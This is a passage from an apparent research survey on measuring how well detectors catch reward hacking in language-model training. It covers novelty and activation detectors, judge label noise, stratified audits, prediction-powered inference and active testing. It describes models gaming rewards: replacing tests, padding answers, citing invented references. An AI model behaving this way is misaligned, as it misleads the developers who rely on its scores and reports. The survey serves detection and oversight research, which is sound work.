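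*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduced TRACE, which covers 54 kinds of coding exploit. A model detected exploits better when a trajectory was grouped with more harmless ones. This partly supports the idea behind novelty detection, since the harmless trajectories act as a reference set, although a language model makes the comparison instead of a distance formula.

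Labelled collections can also give misleading results for activation detectors. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned one version of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then trained a classifier to tell their activations apart. On versions trained partly or entirely on hacking examples, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.76 and 0.96 against GPT-4o's labels. However, a detector can easily get a high F1 score when exploits are common. If 80% of responses are exploits, flagging every response gives 0.89. The classifier's training labels are also based on which version wrote each response, not on whether the response was an exploit, a weakness similar to that of borrowed outliers.

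All the activation detectors above needed labelled examples, but *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) needs fewer. It computes how each response would change the model's weights in training, clusters these gradients, and has someone inspect a few responses in each cluster to label the cluster. This could find an exploit nobody had listed, provided the exploit forms its own cluster and the inspected responses reveal it.

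Another approach is to build the label into the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known exploits in text games so that a program can determine with certainty whether a model has used one. The program detects only the planted exploits, however, just as a judge given a list of faults detects only those on the list.

### Counting cheating in a frontier model

How evaluators count cheating also affects measurements of the most capable models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts cheating. METR does not regard these figures as robust.

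An evaluator can count a run that cheats as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Someone has to identify the cheating first, and the automatic score can't do that because it is what the cheating fools. A detector's mistakes can therefore affect the headline result even on tasks with a checker. The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, so a modest number of misses could matter a great deal.

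### From code and maths to prose

The case for novelty detection in prose assumes that a learned reward model makes more mistakes on text unlike its training data. This assumption doesn't apply to a test script, which has no training data. The gap in the LeetCode environment existed from the start, and a policy could exploit it without drifting into text on which a learned scorer becomes unreliable. Results on replaced tests are therefore weak evidence about whether distance tracks a reward model's errors. The study by Yu and colleagues is more relevant because it combines a learned reward model with an independent check of the truth.

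Even that study's results are probably better than we should expect in prose. A maths problem has one right answer, and most good responses to it are similar, so penalising atypical responses does little harm. Good letters of condolence can all differ from one another, and the most unusual of 512 may be the best, so the same penalty may remove the best response.

Faults in prose also tend to vary by degree. Padding can grow one sentence at a time, whereas an answer either replaces its test or doesn't. The monitors that Feng and colleagues tested on unseen failures in dialogue caught fewer than half of them, even with novelty scores. Jiang and colleagues' best detector found 99% of shortcuts at the same false-positive rate, but it was trained on thousands of labelled shortcuts, and someone looking for unknown exploits in prose has no such examples.

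Learned detectors also transfer badly between formats. In *RH-Detect*, a model fine-tuned on open-ended responses had an AUROC of 0.997 on similar responses and 0.45 on multiple-choice questions, while one trained on the multiple-choice questions had 0.999 on those and 0.49 on open-ended responses. A detector's near-perfect score on code is therefore weak evidence that it will work on essays.

Failures on checkable tasks may carry over to prose better than successes. The Wordle diagnostics could not distinguish exploitation from equally large harmless changes, even with exact probabilities and only 156 possible moves. Prose can change harmlessly in far more ways, so there is no obvious reason to expect the same diagnostics to do better on it, although one small study with a single seed can't settle this. The collapse of the word-frequency detector suggests a similar risk for any detector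 that is also used as a training penalty.

Researchers could get closer to prose by using questions that call for a written explanation but have a known answer. They would train a policy against a learned reward model that scores the whole response without access to the correct answer, then calculate the detector's AUROC among highly rewarded responses to the same question at each checkpoint. Comparing responses with the known answers would reliably label persuasive wrong answers, but not correct answers buried in padding. To label those, researchers would still need people or a judge like the one Miao and colleagues used for dialogue.

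## What can be estimated with no labels, faulty labels or few labels

Nobody can read every response that a policy writes during training. Statistical methods can't recover a detector's AUROC without any labels, but they can produce more precise estimates from a few hundred good labels and correct some of the errors in faulty ones.

### Two worlds with identical scores

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses, all with high proxy rewards. Fifty cite journal articles, and a detector gives these the 50 highest novelty scores. Another 50 recommend a drug dose in ordinary prose, and their scores are spread evenly among the remaining 950. In one scenario, the articles don't exist and the doses are right. In the other, the articles exist and the doses are wrong. The other 900 responses are good in both.

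The texts, rewards and novelty scores are the same in both worlds, but different texts are exploits. The detector's AUROC is 1 in the first world. In the second it is 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, because the 50 harmless citations outrank every exploit. A formula that uses only texts, rewards and scores must give the same AUROC estimate in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one of them. Someone could look up the articles to find out which world this is, but they would then be supplying labels.

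Any label-free estimate depends on an assumption about which responses are exploits. Siddiquee, Rafsani and colleagues (2026) make theirs explicit in *AUCp*. Their pseudo-AUC treats every reference item as normal and every unlabelled test item as abnormal, then calculates the AUROC as usual. They designed it for medical scans, where healthy people in the reference and test sets can come from the same population, so a score that separates the two sets is probably responding to disease. They acknowledge that a model could reach a pseudo-AUC of 1 by scoring the healthy test scans as abnormal too, but argue that a large, representative reference set prevents this.

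Even a very large set of SFT responses doesn't represent the good responses that training has made possible for a policy. Suppose 5% of a policy's responses are exploits. Detector A ranks an exploit above an SFT response 90% of the time and can't tell the policy's other responses from SFT text. Its pseudo-AUC is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.52. Detector B ranks any policy response above an SFT response 80% of the time, whether or not it is an exploit, so its pseudo-AUC is 0.80. B scores higher, but it is useless for finding exploits among the policy's responses.

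### Choosing a detector without labels

The largest test of label-free selection is by Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*. They ran 297 candidate models, made from eight detection algorithms with different settings, on 39 datasets. They then tested seven families of strategies for choosing a good model for each dataset without labels, and used the labels only to grade the choices.

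Some strategies evaluate each model separately, for example by how cleanly its scores divide into a high group and a low group. None of these did significantly better than choosing a model at random. This is unsurprising for measures that use only the scores, because a model that randomly assigned 0 or 1 to each item would do well on them.

Other strategies prefer models that agree with the rest of the pool. These beat random choice, but not an isolation forest (a fast, standard detector built from randomised decision trees) with random settings. Average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, had a mean of 0.34 for random choice, 0.37 to 0.40 for the consensus strategies and 0.40 for the isolation forest. The isolation forest was only about as good as the 84th-best model on each dataset. Ma and colleagues conclude that none of the strategies would be useful in practice, since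 nobody would train a large pool of models to match one that is quick to train.

*Towards Unsupervised Validation of Anomaly-Detection Models* (2024) gives more support to consensus. It reports that an ensemble's agreement on the extreme outliers, combined with disagreement on the exact order of ordinary items, is a reliable sign that the ensemble is valid. But agreement is also a function of the scores, so it would be the same in both worlds above. If every detector in a pool measures distance from SFT text, their agreement mostly shows that they measure the same thing.

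### Mass-volume curves

One of the strategies that failed in Ma and colleagues' study has a clear mathematical rationale. Goix (2016), in *How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?*, starts from the common assumption that anomalies lie where normal data are sparse. A good detector should then enclose most of the normal data in as small a region as possible. For a novelty score $s$ and a random reference item $X$, the mass-volume curve is

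$$\mathrm{MV}(\alpha) = \min_u\,\mathrm{volume}\{x : s(x) \le u\} \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(s(X) \le u) \ge \alpha$$

The mass-volume curve gives the volume of the region that a detector leaves unflagged when it accepts a share $\alpha$ of normal data. Goix grades detectors by the area under this curve between $\alpha = 0.9$ and $0.999$, where a smaller area is better.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, with variances of 4 and 0.25, the region that accepts 95% of the reference codes is an ellipse with an area of about 19 under the Mahalanobis distance and a circle with an area of about 49 under ordinary distance. The criterion therefore ranks the Mahalanobis distance higher, and for Gaussian data no other score can do better. But the ranking would be the same whether the exploits were at (2, 2), which the Mahalanobis distance flags, or at (1, 0.2), which it doesn't.

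Goix tested the mass-volume criterion and the closely related excess-mass criterion on 12 labelled datasets with three detectors. Excess mass ranked 28 of the 36 pairs of detectors (78%) in the same order as AUROC, and mass-volume did so for 75%. Goix concluded that labels are almost unnecessary. The results of Ma and colleagues suggest otherwise, although their task of picking a good model out of 297 is also harder than comparing three quite different algorithms.

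Estimating volumes also becomes impractical beyond about eight dimensions, which is a problem for high-dimensional latent spaces. Goix repeats the calculation on random sets of five features and averages the results. This can miss detector behaviour that depends on all the coordinates together. For example, the earlier shift of 0.6 standard deviations in all 128 coordinates was enough for the detector to flag a response, but it adds only 1.8 to the squared distance in any five of them.

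Density also depends on the choice of coordinates. A nonlinear mapping of the codes, such as the extra step in InfoRM's detector, can move a response from a sparse region to a dense one while its text stays the same. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) describes the goal as ranking observations by density. A mass-volume curve is a reasonable measure of success at that, but it doesn't measure whether rare responses are bad.

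### Checks that need few or no labels

A developer can check a detector's false-alarm rate on reference text without labelled outliers. If the threshold is a p-value of 0.01, the detector should flag about 20 of 2,000 held-out SFT responses. The count would rarely exceed 30 by chance. A count of 60 would mean that the Gaussian assumption is wrong or the reference set is too small, and that any outlier proportion calculated for a policy is too high.

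Running the same check on a policy known to be good measures how often the detector flags benign novelty. Annotators need to read a sample of the policy's responses only once to confirm that it is good. If they find no exploits in 300 random responses from an early checkpoint, then with 95% confidence at most about 1% of the checkpoint's responses are exploits. Given that bound, if a detector flags 15% of the checkpoint's responses, at least about 14% of all its responses are false alarms.

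The share of responses flagged also puts a ceiling on precision. If a detector flags 40% of a policy's responses, and the developer is confident that no more than 8% of all the responses are exploits, its precision can't exceed 20%. Recall has no comparable guarantee, because all the exploits could be among the other 60%.

### Labels with random errors

Labels from a language-model judge contain errors, and under one condition their effect on AUROC is simple to calculate. Suppose a judge has marked some of the responses as exploits. Let $a$ be the share of the marked responses that are not exploits, and $b$ the share of the unmarked responses that are. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, show that

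$$\text{observed AUROC} - 0.5 = (1 - a - b)\,(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

The condition is that the judge's errors are unrelated to the detector's score, among the exploits and among the other responses.

To see why, suppose we pick one marked and one unmarked response at random, and let $A$ be the true AUROC. With probability $(1-a)(1-b)$ both labels are right, and the detector ranks the marked response as more novel with probability $A$. With probability $ab$ both labels are wrong, and it does so with probability $1-A$. Otherwise the two responses belong to the same true class, and it does so half the time. Adding the probabilities over these cases gives the formula.

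If 50 of 1,000 responses are exploits, a judge that is right about 97.5% of the exploits and 97.5% of the other responses will, on average, correctly mark 48.75 exploits and wrongly mark 23.75 of the other 950 responses. This is the agreement that Miao and colleagues reported between GPT-4 and human annotators. Then $a$ = 23.75/72.5 = 0.33 and $b$ is about 0.001, so a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 will appear to have an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.67 × 0.4 = 0.77.

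The loss depends heavily on how common exploits are. In the following table, the judge's accuracy is fixed at 97.5% and the detector's true AUROC at 0.90.

| Exploits per 1,000 responses | Share of marked responses that are not exploits | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% | 0.61 |
| 50 | 33% | 0.77 |
| 200 | 9% | 0.86 |
| 500 | 2.5% | 0.88 |

If exploits become more common during training, a detector that stays equally good will appear to improve. A developer who plots its AUROC against training steps, using the same judge throughout, could easily mistake this for a real improvement.

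Comparisons between detectors are more reliable. At any one checkpoint, every detector is scored against the same labels, so errors of this kind shrink all the differences by the same factor without changing the detectors' order. With 50 exploits, a true advantage of 0.05 appears as about 0.03, so confirming it takes more responses. Menon and colleagues give evidence that AUROC and balanced error (the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates) are essentially the only common measures with this property, which precision lacks.

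Inverting the formula to recover the true AUROC from the observed one requires accurate values of $a$ and $b$, which can't be estimated from the faulty labels without further assumptions. Suppose the observed AUROC is 0.77 and the judge finds 97.5% of the exploits. The corrected AUROC is 0.82 if the judge wrongly marks 1% of the other responses as exploits, and 0.98 if it wrongly marks 4%. Distinguishing these two judges requires human labels for a sample of the responses they marked.

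### Errors that follow the score

The condition behind the formula often fails because the judge and the detector can make the same errors. For example, the judge may mistake long, thorough answers for padding, and the detector may give long answers high scores. A gold reward model can likewise share errors with the proxy reward model.

Suppose a detector that has no information about exploits ranks the same 1,000 responses, putting the same judge's 23.75 false alarms at the top and everything else in random order. Its true AUROC is 0.49, because an exploit ranks below the 2.5% of good responses at the top and above the rest half the time. Against the judge's labels, its observed AUROC rises to 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.66, because a third of the marked responses outrank every unmarked one and the other two thirds outrank an unmarked response half the time. Correcting for label noise increases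 the error, since the formula turns 0.66 into 0.74.

The judge's accuracy is 97.5% in both examples, so a high agreement rate can't rule out this problem. It is more useful to have people review the responses the judge marked, checking those with high and low detector scores separately. If the judge's false alarms are concentrated among the high scores, its labels make the detector look better than it is.

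In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan extend part of the theory to label errors that depend on the item. They prove that for a broad class of such errors, a learning method that finds the best ranking under the faulty labels also finds the best ranking under the correct labels. The result concerns learning an ideal ranking from unlimited data, so it does not guarantee that faulty labels will put two imperfect detectors in the right order.

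### A stratified audit

A few hundred careful human labels avoid these problems, but labelling a simple random sample is inefficient. If 5% of responses are exploits, 300 random responses will include only about 15 exploits. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.90 estimated from this sample would have a margin of error of about 0.11.

A better plan is to divide the responses into groups, or strata, by detector score and label a random sample from each. If stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ responses and annotators find $x_h$ exploits among the $n_h$ they label, the estimated total is

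$$\hat{E} = \sum_h N_h\,\frac{x_h}{n_h}$$

so each labelled response stands for $N_h/n_h$ responses. In an invented example, a checkpoint has written 10,000 responses, and the detector flags the 400 with the highest scores.

| Stratum | Responses | Labelled | Exploits found | Each label stands for | Estimated exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 100 | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Just below the threshold | 1,600 | 100 | 10 | 16 | 160 |
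| Low scores | 8,000 | 100 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 71 | | 480 |

The detector's precision is 60%, and its estimated recall is 240/480 = 50%. Without the weights, the recall estimate would be 85%, because the detector flagged 60 of the 71 exploits in the sample. The same weights give an estimate of AUROC, which is the weighted share of pairs of an exploit and a non-exploit that the detector orders correctly. Each pair's weight is the product of its two responses' weights. If pairs within a stratum count as ties, the estimate is 0.87, even though the detector misses an estimated half of the exploits at the threshold in use.

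Labelling only the flagged responses would give the same precision but leave recall almost unknown. None or all of the other 9,600 responses could be exploits, so recall could be anywhere from 2% to 100%. Any study in which people review only flagged responses has this limitation, however many they review.

The low stratum is also the main source of uncertainty. One exploit in 100 labels is compatible with a true rate of 0.03% to 5.4%, or between 2 and 436 exploits among the 8,000 responses. Even if the estimates for the other two strata are exactly right, recall could be anywhere from 29% to 60%. Reading more responses from the low stratum does more than anything else to narrow this range, even though it feels like a waste of effort because they look normal and the detector scores them as normal.

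To estimate the total number of exploits, the best allocation gives each stratum labels in proportion to $N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, where $p_h$ is its exploit rate. In this example, 40 labels go to the flagged responses, 98 to the middle stratum and 162 to the low one. The standard error of the total is then 85, compared with 95 for equal samples and 123 for a simple random sample of 300. The rates aren't known beforehand, so in practice they have to be roughly estimated from a small first round of labels.

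### Adding a judge's predictions

A judge can label all 10,000 responses cheaply, and human labels for a random sample can correct it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for doing this, which grew out of older techniques in survey sampling. For the share of exploits, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)$$

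where $f$ is 1 if the judge marks a response and 0 otherwise, and $y$ is the human label. The first term is the judge's rate on $N$ unlabelled responses. The second is its average error on the $n$ labelled ones.

Suppose the judge marks 9% of 10,000 responses as exploits. People label another 300 random responses from the same checkpoint and find 15 exploits. The judge marks 24 of the 300, including 14 of the 15. It overestimates the rate in this sample by 9/300, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6%.

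The approximate 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ denotes a variance. In the example this is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the human labels alone. The improvement is small because the judge's 11 errors are nearly as frequent as the 15 exploits. If only 1% of responses were exploits and the judge were still wrong 2.5% of the time, using it this way would widen the margin.

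*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the judge's predictions by a weight $\lambda$, chosen from the data. At $\lambda = 0$ the method ignores the judge, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the original method. The best weight in the example is about 0.56, which gives an estimate of 5.6% with a margin of 1.7 points. Human labels alone would need a sample twice as large to match this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is so biased that all its false alarms coincide with high detector scores.

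This guarantee is stronger than the one for faulty labels, but it requires that the labelled responses be a random sample of the responses under study and that the judge not have learned from those labels. Any error in the human labels also carries over into the result. If the annotators don't look up references, the method will produce a precise estimate that wrongly counts invented references as good.

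The method can also estimate a detector's performance. Precision is the average label among flagged responses. Recall is a ratio of two averages: the share of responses that are flagged exploits, divided by the share that are exploits. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated the precision of the top four results in rankings using 30 human annotations and Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements. Adding the model's judgements reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as increasing the number of annotations from 30 to 48 would.

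### Choosing which responses to label

Active testing takes stratification further by giving each response its own probability of being labelled. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses a second model, the surrogate, to predict where the system under test is likely to be wrong, and samples those items more often. When estimating a detector's missed exploits, a judge could be the surrogate. Annotators would then mostly read responses that the detector did not flag but the judge rates as suspicious.

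Since this sample contains too many errors, each label needs a weight. Let $r_m$ be the chance that the $m$-th labelled response had of being chosen at that step, divided by the chance it would have had under random sampling. With $N$ responses in all and $M$ labels to spend, its weight is

$$w_m = 1 - \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(1 - \frac{1}{r_m}\right)$$

The estimated error rate is the average of $w_m$ times the observed error. It is unbiased whatever the surrogate's quality, provided every response has some chance of selection. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $M = 100$, the first response selected has a weight of 0.28 if it was five times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling, and 4.6 if it was a fifth as likely.

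In Kossen and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on simpler datasets and about half as many on a harder one. The surrogate model that guided the sampling had to differ from the model being tested. When one classifier's own uncertainty guided the sampling, the estimates were worse than with random sampling, because the classifier was sometimes confidently wrong. For the same reason, a detector's own scores shouldn't guide the sampling used to evaluate it. The exploits it misses are the responses it scores as most ordinary, so they would rarely be sampled for labelling, and each one that was would have a huge weight in the estimate. Kossen and colleagues reduce this risk by setting a minimum sampling probability for every item.

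*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) develops a similar approach for extremely rare positives, such as one in a million. The method updates the sampling probabilities as labels arrive and tailors them to the evaluator's chosen performance measure.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation for active testing enough to use it on large models, by using a fixed surrogate model that learns from a few examples in its prompt. On text-classification tasks, the error of their estimates was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random sampling. The estimates were poor for one combination of models and dataset, and they traced this to wrong labels in the dataset. A wrong label does most damage on an item that the surrogate made unlikely to be selected, because that label gets a large weight. Exploit labels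 could cause the same problem, since people often disagree on them. The approximate 95% confidence intervals in the paper contained the true error only 88% of the time.

The two approaches can be combined. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) subtract the error predicted by a low-compute model from each observed error, then sample the items where the difference is likely to be large. In their tests on tabular data and images, this gave more accurate estimates than the older form of either approach. They did not test it on language models. If earlier labels affect which items are labelled next, the confidence intervals must also account for that dependence. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods for evaluating AI assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on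 earlier labels.

Each of these estimates describes one checkpoint. For later checkpoints, collecting new labels is more practical than reusing old ones. In principle, a developer could reweight old labels by how likely the new policy is to write the same responses, but in the Wordle study such weights left almost no usable data even for harmless policy changes, and long responses make the problem worse. Auditing 300 responses at each of 20 checkpoints, with three people judging each response, takes 18,000 judgements. This would cost about \$5,400 at the price Dubois and colleagues paid for comparisons, or considerably more if annotators also have to look up references and check doses.
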